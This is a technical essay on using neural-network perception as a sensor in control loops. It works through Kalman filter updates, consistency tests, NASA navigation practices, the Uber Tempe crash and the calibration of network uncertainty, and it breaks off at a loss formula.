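# Feeding Learned Perception into Controllers: Lessons from Classical State Estimation

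## From a camera image to a brake command

State estimation is the engineering practice of estimating quantities a machine needs but cannot measure exactly, such as an aircraft's position, a spacecraft's velocity, or the distance from a car to the vehicle ahead. An estimator uses a stream of imperfect sensor readings to calculate a best current value, called the state estimate, usually with a figure for how far off it might be. The best-known method, the Kalman filter, dates from 1960. Engineers have since developed safeguards for such filters to decide how far to trust an estimate before using it to control a brake or rudder. They designed these safeguards mostly for simple sensors, but many cars, drones and robots now take their measurements from learned perception, meaning neural networks that turn camera, radar or lidar (laser ranging) data into quantities a controller can use.

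### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and also faulted Uber's safety culture. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains an unusually detailed log of the perception software's output in the last seconds before the crash.

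| Seconds before impact | Object's class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar, as in all later rows) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane, beside the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
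| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the SUV's path |

The radar detected her early enough for the car to stop, when she was about 350 feet away. The NTSB estimated that a driver who braked fully within 3.5 seconds of that moment could have stopped before reaching her.

The problem was how the software linked successive detections. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal assigned to its class, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. A single position gives no velocity, so after each change the software predicted that the object would stay where it was. When the class stayed the same, the software used the goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a travel lane and predicted that the object would continue along the left lane with traffic. Both predictions kept the object out of the SUV's lane, so neither indicated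 a hazard, even though the woman was walking sideways into that lane the whole time.

By the time the system predicted that she would be directly in the SUV's path, 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Stopping from that speed at the system's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared takes roughly 27 metres, and she was about 22 metres away. The design imposed a one-second pause before any emergency braking to guard against false alarms. After the pause, braking within the limit could no longer prevent the collision, so the system allowed only an audible alert and a gradual slowdown. The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph.

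Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's class changes, and so that it can predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk will cross the road. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian. The new version also classified her correctly, so we can't tell from the simulation how much keeping the earlier positions helped by itself. Still, an estimator's basic job is to keep a value and revise it as readings arrive, and the software in Tempe discarded an object's earlier positions when its class changed.

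### The control loop

An estimator is one stage in a loop. Suppose a car uses a camera to keep a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. The camera is the sensor, and it records an image. The perception stage turns the image into a measurement of the gap, say 33 metres. The estimator combines that measurement with the information it already had and outputs a state estimate. The controller compares the estimate with the desired gap and computes a brake command, which the actuator, here the braking system, carries out. The car slows down, the gap changes, and the camera records a different image. Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant, which here is the car together with its position relative to the vehicle ahead.

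Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the whole loop for a camera-based cruise control in one line:

x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( h( x(t), e ) ) )

Here x is the true state, including the distance to the vehicle ahead, and e is the environment, such as light, fog and rain. The function h covers every step from the sensor to the finished estimate, the controller g turns that estimate into a command, and f, the physics of the car, determines the next state. Two features of the formula matter for safety. The controller receives only the estimate, never x itself. The estimate also helps determine the next x, so an error in the estimate affects which image the camera takes next.

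### The Kalman update

In this example, the car updates its distance estimate once a second. Before each new image, it predicts the distance by adjusting the last estimate for the speed difference between the two cars. The filter represents the uncertainty in this prediction as a variance, the average squared error, of P = 4 square metres, which corresponds to a typical error of 2 metres. The filter's assumed variance for the new measurement is R = 1 square metre.

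The filter has to settle on a value somewhere between the prediction and the measurement. Write x⁻ for the prediction, y for the measurement and x⁺ for the updated estimate. Then

x⁺ = x⁻ + K (y − x⁻)

The difference in the brackets, called the innovation, is the gap between the measurement and the prediction. The filter multiplies it by the gain K and adds the result to the prediction, so the estimate equals the prediction when K = 0 and the camera measurement when K = 1.

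To find the best K, write the measurement as the true distance plus an error, y = x + v, and work out the error that remains after the update:

x − x⁺ = (1 − K)(x − x⁻) − K v

So the new error is a blend of the old prediction error and the measurement error. If these two have nothing to do with each other, their variances simply add, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

P⁺ = (1 − K)² P + K² R

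This is the one-dimensional case of what Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook, give as Joseph's formula, and it holds for any gain, good or bad. Setting its derivative with respect to K to zero gives the gain that makes the remaining variance smallest:

K = P / (P + R), and with that gain P⁺ = (1 − K) P

In the example, K = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the updated variance is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 square metres, lower than that of the prediction alone (4) or the camera alone (1). If the prediction was 30 metres and the camera measures 33 metres, the innovation is 3 metres. The filter adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 metres to the prediction, so the new estimate is 32.4 metres.

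The driver ahead may brake or speed up during the second before the next update, so the filter adds 3.2 square metres to the variance. This raises the variance from 0.8 back to 4 square metres, its value at the start of the cycle, so the gain stays at 0.8 from one second to the next. A filter that tracks several quantities at once does the same arithmetic with matrices. It replaces the single variance with a covariance matrix, which describes how large the errors are and how they vary together.

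The measurement y appears in the formula for the estimate but not in the formulas for K and P⁺. Carpenter and D'Souza point out that for a linear filter one can compute the whole sequence of gains in advance and store it as a table. Camera readings of 33 metres and 300 metres therefore leave the filter with the same updated variance, 0.8, which follows from the value chosen for R. It takes a separate check to determine whether the filter is consistent, meaning that its actual errors are as large as its covariance implies.

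The derivation also assumes that the measurement error v averages to zero, has variance R, and is unrelated both to the prediction error and to the measurement errors at other times. To show that no other estimator does better, Kalman also needed linear equations and Gaussian errors. Carpenter and D'Souza write that such assumptions almost never hold in real navigation. Yet by their account NASA flew the extended Kalman filter, the version for nonlinear problems, on dozens of missions in the Gemini and Apollo era and on over a hundred Space Shuttle flights, with no failure attributed to it. Much of their handbook describes the techniques that made this possible. A filter can still work when an assumption is false, provided the engineers know roughly how it is false and allow for that in the design.

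### A neural network in the sensor's place

A radar measures distance fairly directly, by timing an echo. A camera records only brightness and colour, so the system must estimate distance from the pixels. In learned perception, it does this with a neural network trained on many images for which the correct distance is known.

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, call the result a virtual sensor. The image z depends on the state of the car and its surroundings in some complicated way that nobody can write down. A learned map p takes the image and returns

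y = p(z) = C x + e

where C picks out the part of the state that the network estimates (in the running example, the distance) and e is now the network's error. Seen from the filter, nothing has changed. A number still arrives once a second, and the update works as before.

The error e has changed. Dean and colleagues consider it clear that perception errors will not be Gaussian, and conclude that the textbook combination of a Kalman filter with linear feedback is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. That alone is a fairly mild loss. The derivation of K above did not assume Gaussian errors, so if R is right and the errors are unrelated to one another, 0.8 is still the right gain for a filter of this form and 0.8 square metres is still the right variance. The other assumptions are more worrying. In the basic model that Dean and colleagues analyse, the error is deterministic, because a given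 position always produces the same image and therefore the same error.

The engineer must also choose a value for R. According to Miao and colleagues, networks such as YOLO, which finds objects in images, and LaneNet, which finds lane markings, come without any error specification, and their accuracy depends on light and weather in complex ways. An engineer can measure the network's errors on a set of test images and enter the result as R = 1, but the filter will keep using that value on a foggy morning, when the errors may differ from those on the test images.

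Increasingly, the network is a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. An engineer might take a model already trained on an enormous collection of images and adapt it to estimate distances using comparatively few labelled examples. The adapted model may handle scenes the engineer never thought to collect, but the engineer knows less about its training data.

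### Estimates or actions

In a control loop, a foundation model or any other network can serve as the sensor, as above, and pass an explicit estimate to an estimator and a controller. Alternatively, it can replace the whole chain and output the action.

The explicit version is older. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a series of modules for sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, which engineers can debug and replace one by one. Control theory offers some support for this split. Miao and colleagues note that, under suitable assumptions, designing the estimator and the controller separately does not reduce performance.

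Critics of the modular design have good arguments, though. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) says that errors accumulate from module to module and that modules optimise for different things. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that a planner may have to work from delayed or discretised summaries that leave out information the sensors captured. The Tempe crash fits that criticism rather well, because the lidar kept returning positions while the path prediction received a label that flipped between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other".

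The alternative is called end-to-end driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez date its commercial breakthrough to 2024, when version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving replaced the chain from camera input to vehicle actuation with a single network. In the supervised product, the driver remains responsible. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that such systems handle rare situations better than hand-written rules, but they call the operational evidence early. When the network is a foundation model that maps images and an instruction to actions, researchers call it a vision-language-action model.

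In practice the two designs overlap. Guan and colleagues complain that "end-to-end" has become an overloaded term, since many systems called that keep internal maps of the scene, and some keep safety filters. Early end-to-end networks produced steering commands, while newer ones tend to produce a trajectory, a planned path over the next few seconds, which a conventional controller can follow.

What the classical safeguards can check depends on what the network outputs. A Kalman filter compares a predicted distance with a measured one, and the difference is the innovation. If the network outputs "brake at 30 percent", there is no measured distance, so there is no innovation and no measurement noise for R to describe. A trajectory is somewhat better, because downstream software can test whether the car can physically follow it and whether it runs into anything another sensor has detected. But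 an engineer cannot tell from a smooth, feasible trajectory whether the network placed the vehicle ahead at 33 metres or at 45.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Suppose the vehicle ahead is 33 metres away and the car's estimate is 45. The cause may be what engineers call a fault, a departure from specified behaviour, such as a loose cable or a sensor stuck on an old reading. Engineers have good methods for catching faults. The ISO standard *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) gives the example of a system with two temperature sensors that treats a difference of 5 °C or more between them as a fault and switches to a safe state.

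But perhaps nothing has broken. The sun is low, the camera is working as designed, the software is running the network exactly as trained, and the network outputs 45 for this image. This is a functional insufficiency, a limit of the specification or of performance that can cause harm even though every part works. The low sun is the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the limit into hazardous behaviour. A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases, and its introduction singles out machine learning as a place where they matter. ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could be read as a kind of systematic fault, but keeps the two apart because the remedies differ. The functional safety standard assumes that the intended function is safe and looks for deviations from it, so it doesn't help when the intended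 function itself causes the harm.

The Tempe crash is an example of insufficiency. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip. It discarded the woman's earlier positions by design, and it could not assign her the goal of crossing mid-road because nobody had specified that goal. The gap was also easy to foresee, since Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times and the company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers. The NTSB wrote of "functional limitations" that Uber had not adequately managed, which is close to the language ISO adopted a few years later.

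This kind of error becomes an everyday concern with a learned sensor, because a network has no written specification that a wrong distance would violate. Each inherited safeguard depends on assumptions about how measurements go wrong. These safeguards include the filter's covariance, the tests that reject bad readings, the bounds on rare errors, the controller's margins and the fallback when an estimate fails. An engineer who replaces a radar with a network has to check whether each one still works.

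## How a Kalman filter decides how far to trust a measurement

The running example had one unknown, the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the filter weighted each camera reading by K = P/(P + R). P follows from the engineer's assumptions about how the gap changes between images, and R from an assumption about the camera, so neither comes from the reading itself. If those assumptions are badly wrong, the weight is too. Engineers therefore test the assumptions before they use a filter for control, and they have standard fixes for the common ways the assumptions fail.

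### Predict and update with several quantities

A real cruise control also needs the relative speed of the two cars. Let x now stand for distance and relative speed together. The matrix Φ carries x forward by one second, Q is the covariance of the disturbances that the model cannot predict (the 3.2 square metres of the earlier example), and H converts a state into the measurement it should produce. Before each image, the filter predicts:

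x⁻ = Φ x⁺

P⁻ = Φ P⁺ Φᵀ + Q

where x⁺ and P⁺ on the right are the results of the previous cycle. After the image, it updates:

S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R

K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹

x⁺ = x⁻ + K (y − H x⁻)

P⁺ = (I − K H) P⁻ (I − K H)ᵀ + K R Kᵀ

S is the filter's predicted covariance for the innovation. When the filter estimates a single quantity that is measured directly, H equals 1 and these formulas reduce to those in the earlier example.

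The matrix version can also correct quantities that the sensor doesn't measure. Suppose P⁻ contains a variance of 4 for distance, a variance of 1 for relative speed, and a covariance of 1.5 between them, because a car that is farther away than predicted has probably been pulling away faster than predicted. With R = 1, S is 4 + 1 = 5, and the two gains are 4/5 = 0.8 and 1.5/5 = 0.3. An innovation of 3 metres then raises the distance by 2.4 metres and the relative speed by 0.9 metres per second, although the camera measured only distance. Both gains depend on R through S, so a wrong R distorts the speed estimate as well as the distance estimate.

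When the physics or the sensor is nonlinear, the extended Kalman filter predicts with the full equations and takes Φ and H from their derivatives at the current estimate. The covariance then depends on the estimate, so when the estimate is far from the true state, the filter also computes its covariance from the wrong derivatives.

### The assumptions behind the covariance

P is the actual covariance of the error only under the following conditions.

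| Assumption | In the running example | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics | The gap changes by the speed difference, plus a random part with variance 3.2 | Errors between images grow faster or slower than P⁻ |
| Zero-mean error | The camera reads neither long nor short on average | The estimate settles at the wrong distance |
| No correlation over time | This second's error has no bearing on the next one | Repeated readings add less information than the filter counts |
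| Known variance | R = 1 square metre | The gain and the covariance are both wrong |
| Error independent of the state | The error is as large at 10 metres as at 100 | A single R is too small at some distances and too large at others |
| Near-linearity | A straight-line approximation holds across the likely errors | The update shrinks P more than it shrinks the error |

The formulas return a P whether or not these conditions hold.

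### How a filter diverges

Suppose a filter tracks only distance, and an engineer sets Q to zero because the two cars usually keep a steady gap. The filter then treats every reading as a measurement of the same fixed distance, so its estimate becomes the average of all readings so far. After n readings, the variance and the gain are both 1/n.

If the gap starts at 45 metres and shrinks by half a metre per second, it is 15 metres after a minute. The estimate, an average over the whole minute, is about 30 metres, with a computed standard deviation of 0.13 metres. The latest reading differs from the prediction by 15 metres, but with a gain of 1/60 it moves the estimate by only 25 centimetres.

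Engineers call this divergence. The covariance shrinks faster than the error, the gain shrinks with it, and the readings that could correct the estimate have almost no effect. A gate rejects any measurement whose innovation exceeds a threshold, so it makes divergence worse by discarding the good readings entirely. A positive Q helps because it keeps P⁻ from falling below Q. But the covariance can also shrink too fast for other reasons, so engineers need a way to detect when it does.

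### Two consistency tests

The most direct check compares the filter's errors with its covariance. If e is the true state minus the estimate, the normalised estimation error squared (NEES) is

NEES = eᵀ (P⁺)⁻¹ e

For a single quantity, the normalized estimation error squared (NEES) is the squared error divided by the variance. Its average should equal the number of quantities in x. Many engineers divide by that number so that the target is always 1. *Probe Sets for Nonlinear Kalman Filtering* (2026) does this and uses a band from 0.5 to 2 to compare filters.

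NEES requires the true state, which engineers have in a simulation but not on the road. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) needs only the filter's own numbers. With ν for the innovation,

NIS = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

and the average should equal the number of quantities measured.

A single value of either statistic is weak evidence because the range of acceptable values is wide. For a quantity with three components, *CoCo-InEKF* (2026), which tests a robot's filter on simulated dance motions, gives 95 percent bounds on the NEES of 0.22 and 9.35. Engineers therefore average values from many time steps. *Real-time Estimator of Actuator Control and Health (REACH)* (2026), which uses an eel-like soft robot, averages the NIS over a window of time steps and tunes the filter's noise settings until the average falls between a lower and an upper bound.

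Take the running example again, with R = 1. Suppose the camera's actual standard deviation is 2.4 metres, so its variance is 5.76. The filter's covariance doesn't depend on the readings, so the gain stays at 0.8 and the computed variance at 0.8. The actual error variance A obeys the same update formula with the true numbers in it:

A = (1 − 0.8)² (A + 3.2) + 0.8² × 5.76

which gives A = 3.97, or a standard deviation of 1.99 metres. The innovations should have a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, and they actually have 3.97 + 3.2 + 5.76 = 12.93, about 2.6 times as much.

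| | R = 1 (wrong) | R = 5.76 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Standard deviation computed by the filter | 0.89 m | 1.73 m |
| Actual standard deviation of the error | 1.99 m | 1.73 m |
| Average NEES | 5.0 | 1 |
| Average NIS | 2.6 | 1 |

The estimate is only slightly worse, with a typical error of 1.99 metres instead of the 1.73 that the right R would have given. The stated uncertainty is too small by a factor of 2.2, which is much more dangerous. An engineer who allows a margin of three standard deviations would set it at 2.7 metres and expect Gaussian errors to exceed it 0.3 percent of the time, but they would exceed it about 18 percent of the time.

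Averaging the NIS over 20 updates would usually reveal the mistake. In a consistent filter, that average stays below 1.57 in 95 percent of cases. With the wrong R, it would exceed 1.57 about nine times in ten.

The NIS test can miss a constant sensor bias, though. If the camera always reads 5 metres too long, the estimate settles 5 metres too long as well, so the predictions agree with the readings and the average NIS stays at 1. The average NEES would be about 32, but computing it requires the true distance.

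A high NIS also does not show which assumption failed. *REACH* treats it as a sign of bias, but the camera in the table has no bias. The average NIS would still be 2.6 if R = 1 were correct and the vehicle ahead were more erratic, with a Q of 10.8 instead of 3.2. The actual error would then be only 1.06 metres, and the remedy would be to raise the gain to 0.92 instead of lowering it to 0.52. The signs of successive innovations can help distinguish the two cases, since they tend to alternate when the gain is too high and to match when it is too low.

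Engineers need to include every innovation when they average the normalized innovation squared (NIS). *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the usual interpretation of the NIS fails when the average covers only measurements that passed a gate, because the gate has already removed the largest values.

### Practices in NASA's handbook

The handbook edited by Carpenter and D'Souza, now in its second edition, collects the methods NASA's navigators use to handle these failures. Several of these methods compensate for a particular assumption that doesn't hold.

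Bias states deal with errors that persist. The engineer adds the sensor's bias to x as one more quantity to estimate, and the filter subtracts it from the readings. The bias needs its own model of how it changes. If the engineer models it as a constant, its variance falls towards zero as data accumulate, and the filter stops correcting it even if it later drifts. If the engineer lets it wander freely, its variance grows without limit whenever measurements stop for a long time. The handbook recommends a compromise called a first-order Gauss-Markov process:

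b(t + Δt) = e^(−Δt/τ) b(t) + new noise

Here the old bias decays with a time constant τ while new noise replaces it, so the variance of the bias levels off at a value the engineer can choose.

A bias state works only if the filter can use the measurements to distinguish the bias from everything else. In the running example it can't, because a camera that overstates the distance by 5 metres gives the same readings as an accurate camera behind a car 5 metres farther away. The engineer can instead treat the bias as a consider parameter, an idea that Stanley Schmidt introduced to save computing time on the flight computers of the 1960s. The filter doesn't estimate the bias, but it carries the bias's variance through every calculation. If the engineer expects a camera bias of around 2 metres, the settled gain in the running example is still 0.8, but the computed variance rises from 0.8 to 0.8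 + 4 = 4.8 square metres. The estimate is no better than before, but its stated uncertainty is now a realistic 2.2 metres instead of 0.89. If a filter ignores the uncertainty of such parameters, its covariance can become too optimistic, which navigators sometimes call "filter smugness".

Underweighting compensates for nonlinearity that a linearised filter ignores. Suppose a spacecraft measures its range to another one 100 metres away, and its estimate of their relative position is 10 metres off to the side. By Pythagoras, the sideways error changes the range by about half a metre. The filter leaves this change out, because to first order a sideways shift doesn't affect the range. If the range sensor is accurate to 0.1 metres, the neglected change is five times the noise, yet the filter still shrinks its covariance as if the reading were good to 0.1 metres.

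William Lear worked out the remedy for the Space Shuttle in the early 1970s, partly by trial and error. He increased the predicted innovation covariance in proportion to the filter's prior uncertainty:

S = (1 + β) H P⁻ Hᵀ + R

The Shuttle used β = 0.2 whenever the position uncertainty exceeded 1,000 metres, and zero otherwise. When a filter estimates a single quantity with a very large P⁻ and a very accurate sensor, one reading without underweighting cuts the variance to R. With β = 0.2, and with the added term counted as noise in the covariance update, one reading cuts it to about a sixth of its former value. A standard deviation of 2,000 metres becomes roughly 800, and later readings reduce it further.

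An engineer could also slow the filter down by inflating R, but the handbook advises against it because the neglected effect depends on how uncertain the filter was beforehand, not on the sensor's noise.

Zanetti, DeMars and Bishop (2009), in *On Underweighting Nonlinear Measurements*, simulated a spacecraft using lidar to approach another spacecraft. In each of 100 runs, the lidar tracked the target for about 1.3 hours, lost it for four minutes, and found it again. Without underweighting, the filter's covariance shrank sharply as soon as readings resumed, but in many runs the actual error did not. The next reading lay more than five predicted standard deviations from the prediction, so the filter rejected it. With rejection turned off, the filter diverged. With underweighting, using a coefficient they derived from the geometry, the filter converged again, and its computed standard deviations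 nearly matched the spread of the errors across the 100 runs.

That comparison is an example of Monte Carlo analysis, which the handbook treats as the main way to tune a covariance before flight. Engineers simulate the same mission many times with different random errors and check at each moment whether the spread of the true errors matches P. They have to do this before launch, because afterwards they don't know the true state and can only compare one estimate with another. For the Deep Impact mission, which hit a comet in 2005, engineers chose the filter's parameters using many thousands of these simulations.

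An error budget breaks the total down by source. In the running example, the error variance at a gain of 0.8 is

0.13 + 0.67 R

where 0.13 comes from the unpredictable motion of the vehicle ahead and the rest from the camera. With R = 1 the camera contributes five sixths of the total, so the engineer knows that the camera's variance is the number to check. The same formula provides a sensitivity analysis, since every extra square metre of camera variance adds 0.67 to the result. If the true variance is 5.76, the total is the 3.97 calculated above.

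### The no-failure record

NASA's record of flying extended Kalman filters without an attributed failure also covers "numerous robotic missions", though that record depends somewhat on what counts as part of the filter. A later chapter describes Deep Space 1, a probe launched in 1998, flying past the asteroid Braille. Its engineers expected the asteroid to be so bright that they did little to screen out bad data. The first reading was spurious, presumably from a cosmic ray, and it shifted the orbit estimate by 30 kilometres. The filter never recovered, and the camera pointed the wrong way for the whole encounter. The chapter fairly blames the lack of screening, but a car or spacecraft fails whether the fault is in the screening or the filter.

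The filter's track record reflects the work around it as well as the filter itself. In the foreword to the second edition, Robert Bishop lists what Apollo and Shuttle navigators relied on (Monte Carlo analysis, error budgets, sensitivity analysis) and complains that many of these tools seem to have been lost. Engineers also used physical tests, and before the Mars Science Laboratory landed, they flew its landing radar on aircraft along much the same profile as the real descent. A small fraction of velocity readings were wrong by 40 metres per second, while good readings were typically accurate to within 1 metre per second, so they set the filter up to handle such errors. During the landing, the radar also measured blowing dust, which reduced accuracy somewhat, and they changed the settings for the next rover to reject it.

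The editors warn against assuming that the practices of one discipline carry over to another that only looks similar. A team that applies the Kalman filter's equations to a road camera can't treat the filter's record in other applications as evidence that it will work there.

### Artemis I

NASA's Orion capsule flew uncrewed around the Moon in late 2022, and its navigation used most of the practices above. *Extended Kalman Filter Performance on the Artemis-1 Mission* (Sullivan and D'Souza) describes the capsule's four extended Kalman filters. After an earlier test flight, engineers had enlarged the ascent and entry filter from 28 states to 40. The new version has 12 bias states for GPS ranges, one per receiver channel, because the range errors are heavily correlated over time. The software can treat any sensor parameter as a consider parameter. Underweighting was available at three points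 when accurate GPS readings might arrive after a gap: when the capsule shed its launch abort system, when it came back within range of the GPS satellites, and after the radio blackout of re-entry. The engineers tuned the process noise with extensive Monte Carlo runs.

Over 25 days, the filters accepted millions of star tracker readings and well over 100,000 GPS readings. They rejected none.

The absence of rejections is good evidence that the filter was not grossly overconfident, because a covariance that was much too small would have made the gate reject ordinary readings. It is weaker evidence that the covariance was the right size. The gate was an adjustable multiple of the predicted standard deviation. If that multiple had been three, a perfectly consistent filter with Gaussian errors would have rejected about one reading in 370, or about 150 of the 55,201 GPS readings that the first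 navigation channel used on the way out. Zero rejections suggest a wider gate, an R that overstated the measurement noise, or very clean input.

The filters received clean input. Separate software checked every sensor before its data reached a filter. The star trackers stopped reporting an attitude when separation debris, radiation or the capsule's thruster plumes disturbed them, and resumed only after finding the stars again, so the filters had nothing to reject. A network trained to output a distance, however, gives one for every image, including those it cannot interpret, unless its designers add a way to withhold it.

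Orion's navigation camera software located the centre of the Earth or Moon in the image to find direction, and measured its apparent diameter to find range. In the first two-hour test using images of the Earth, the range innovations (measured minus predicted range) settled around zero at the expected noise level after about half an hour, and over the flight the filter accepted more than 700 such measurements. Engineers can trace how an error in the measured diameter becomes an error in range, but they have no comparable formula for a network's distance estimate.

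### Where R comes from

Engineers often set R to a value other than the one on the sensor's data sheet or the one they get by measuring the noise. NASA's experience with two Earth-observing satellites, Aqua and Aura, shows why. Their operators use the covariance of the position estimates to judge the risk of collisions. If it is too small, a dangerous approach can look safe, and if it is too large, the team wastes time on false alarms.

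In *Filter Tuning Using the Chi-squared Statistic*, Lilly-Salkowski tested the covariance by predicting each satellite's position 47 hours ahead, every day for three months except the days around manoeuvres. Lilly-Salkowski compared the predictions with the orbit that the same software later computed from tracking data, which is a good but not independent stand-in for the truth. The statistic was the NEES for three position components, so the ideal average was 3.

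The filter in daily use assumed that speed measurements from ground stations had a noise of 5 centimetres per second. The innovations were much smaller than that implied, so Lilly-Salkowski cut the figure to about 0.5 on average and made similar cuts for tracking through relay satellites. The average prediction error fell from 205 to 184 metres for the Aqua satellite and from 195 to 183 for Aura. But the covariance got much worse. Average NEES rose from 3.29 to 9.88 for Aqua and from 2.23 to 7.99 for Aura, which the paper calls "false confidence".

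The inflated measurement noise in the old R had probably also compensated for errors in the model of air drag, which is hard to predict for a satellite. Raising the noise figures part of the way back made the covariance more realistic but reduced accuracy. Lilly-Salkowski then added process noise instead, which is where uncertainty about drag belongs. After twelve tuning runs, the averages were still 7.59 and 5.79. Aqua's actual errors along its orbit varied widely from day to day, with a standard deviation of 158 metres, while the filter's estimated uncertainty varied by only 44 metres, so no constant setting could fit both the days with small errors and the days with large ones.

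## Uncertainty estimates from neural networks

A camera's errors, like the Aqua satellite's prediction errors, can vary too much for any constant R to fit. A neural network can instead output a variance along with each measurement, perhaps 1 square metre for a nearby car in clear air and 16 for a distant one in haze. The filter would use that variance as R for that update. This helps only if the variance matches the network's errors on images it did not train on.

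### Training a network to output a variance

Nobody can label an image with its correct variance, since a single image yields a single error. Training uses those errors directly. Suppose the network outputs a distance and a variance R, and the true distance shows an error of e. If the error were Gaussian with variance R, its probability density would be exp(−e²/2R) / √(2πR). Training adjusts the network to make the observed errors as probable as possible, which means minimising the negative logarithm of that density:

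ℓ = ½ (e²/R + ln R + ln 2π)

This loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. The first term is large when the network makes a large error but outputs a small variance. Without the second term, the network could reduce the loss by outputting a very large variance for every input.

If the training images for which the network outputs the same R have mean squared error m, their average loss is ½ (m/R + ln R + ln 2π). Its derivative with respect to R is ½ (1/R − m/R²), which is zero at R = m, where the loss is lowest. If m is 4 square metres, the loss without its constant term is 1.19 at R = 4, 1.51 at R = 16 and 2.00 at R = 1. Halving the standard deviation from its optimal value therefore raises the loss more than doubling it does.

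At best, the variance that the network outputs is its mean squared error over the training images that it treats alike. This improves on using a single noise covariance R for all images, but it is weaker than a sensor specification because it is an average over a particular collection of images, whereas a radar's data sheet gives an accuracy that should hold for every target within the listed ranges and conditions.

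This matters most when conditions change. Suppose 90 percent of the training images are clear, with a mean squared error of 1, and 10 percent are hazy, with a mean squared error of 11. If the network's internal features don't distinguish the two, the best single R is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. During a whole morning of haze, the network then outputs a standard deviation of 1.4 metres when the actual value is 3.3 metres.

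The mean squared error also combines bias with scatter. If a network's readings are on average 5 metres too long, with a variance of 1 square metre, the best R is 25 + 1 = 26. A filter treats all of this error as random noise that it can average away. In the cruise-control example, a filter with R = 26 would settle at a computed standard deviation of about 2.8 metres, while its estimate stayed about 5 metres too long.

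Finally, training often reduces the network's errors on the training images well below its errors on new ones. A variance fitted to the training errors is then too small for the images the car sees on the road.

### Data noise and model ignorance

Some errors remain no matter how much data the network trains on. A car 150 metres away covers only a few pixels, and those pixels are compatible with many distances. Researchers call this noise in the data, or aleatoric uncertainty. Other errors occur because the training data lacked something, such as a car riding backwards on a tow truck, and more data would reduce them. This is called epistemic uncertainty. The variance loss handles noise in the data fairly well, because the training images contain it. But a training set without tow trucks contains no errors on tow trucks, so the network cannot learn how large those errors are.

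Ensembles estimate model uncertainty. Engineers train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and compare their outputs. The total variance is the average of the variances the networks output plus the variance of their predictions. If five networks predict 31, 32, 33, 34 and 35 metres, each with a variance of 1, the predictions have a variance of 2 and the total is 3. The predictions should be nearly the same for images similar to the training data and vary more for other images.

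Dropout is a similar method that requires training only one network instead of five. Engineers run the network several times on the same image, switching off a different random subset of its units each time, and use the spread of the results to estimate uncertainty. Both methods depend on the errors differing between networks or runs. Networks trained on the same images can easily make the same mistake, and then their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

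### Calibration, sharpness and ranking

A network can get its uncertainties right in one sense and wrong in another. Suppose half the images show near cars, where the distance error has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and half show far cars, where it is 4 metres. Consider three networks with the same distance errors but different uncertainty outputs:

| Network | Output for near cars | Output for far cars | Average of e²/R |
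|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 m | 4 m | 1 |
| B | 2.9 m | 2.9 m | 1 |
| C | 0.25 m | 1 m | 16 |

Network A does everything well. Network B is calibrated on average, since its variance equals the overall mean squared error, but it is less sharp, with wider uncertainties than necessary (2.9 metres on average, against A's 2.5). It also causes a filter to weight near and far readings equally. With a prediction variance of 4, the filter would use a gain of 0.32 for both, when it should use 0.8 for the near reading and 0.2 for the far one. Network C ranks the images perfectly but is overconfident by a factor of four.

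Network C is easy to repair. An engineer collects labelled images that the network didn't train on, computes the average of e²/R, and multiplies every variance by the result, here 16. This post-hoc rescaling doesn't change the network or the ranking of images by variance. Conformal prediction, a related family of methods, also uses held-out errors, but to set the width of an interval. Rescaling by one constant can't repair network B, because B's outputs don't indicate which images need a larger variance. Rescaling also assumes that the labelled images resemble those the car will encounter.

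### An audit of seven 3D models

Feed-forward 3D reconstruction models are foundation models that take a set of photographs and output a 3D point and a confidence for every pixel in a single pass. Several other programs discard points below a fixed confidence, and one, MP-SfM, converts the confidence into a standard deviation for depth. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the confidence is good enough for such uses. It tested seven released models (DUSt3R, MonST3R, MASt3R, CUT3R, St4RTrack, VGGT and StreamVGGT) on 13 datasets. Most of the models have two outputs to score, so the audit covered 168 combinations of model, dataset and output, with almost 28 billion pixels.

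The models learn their confidence C from a different loss:

L = Σ (C e − α ln C)

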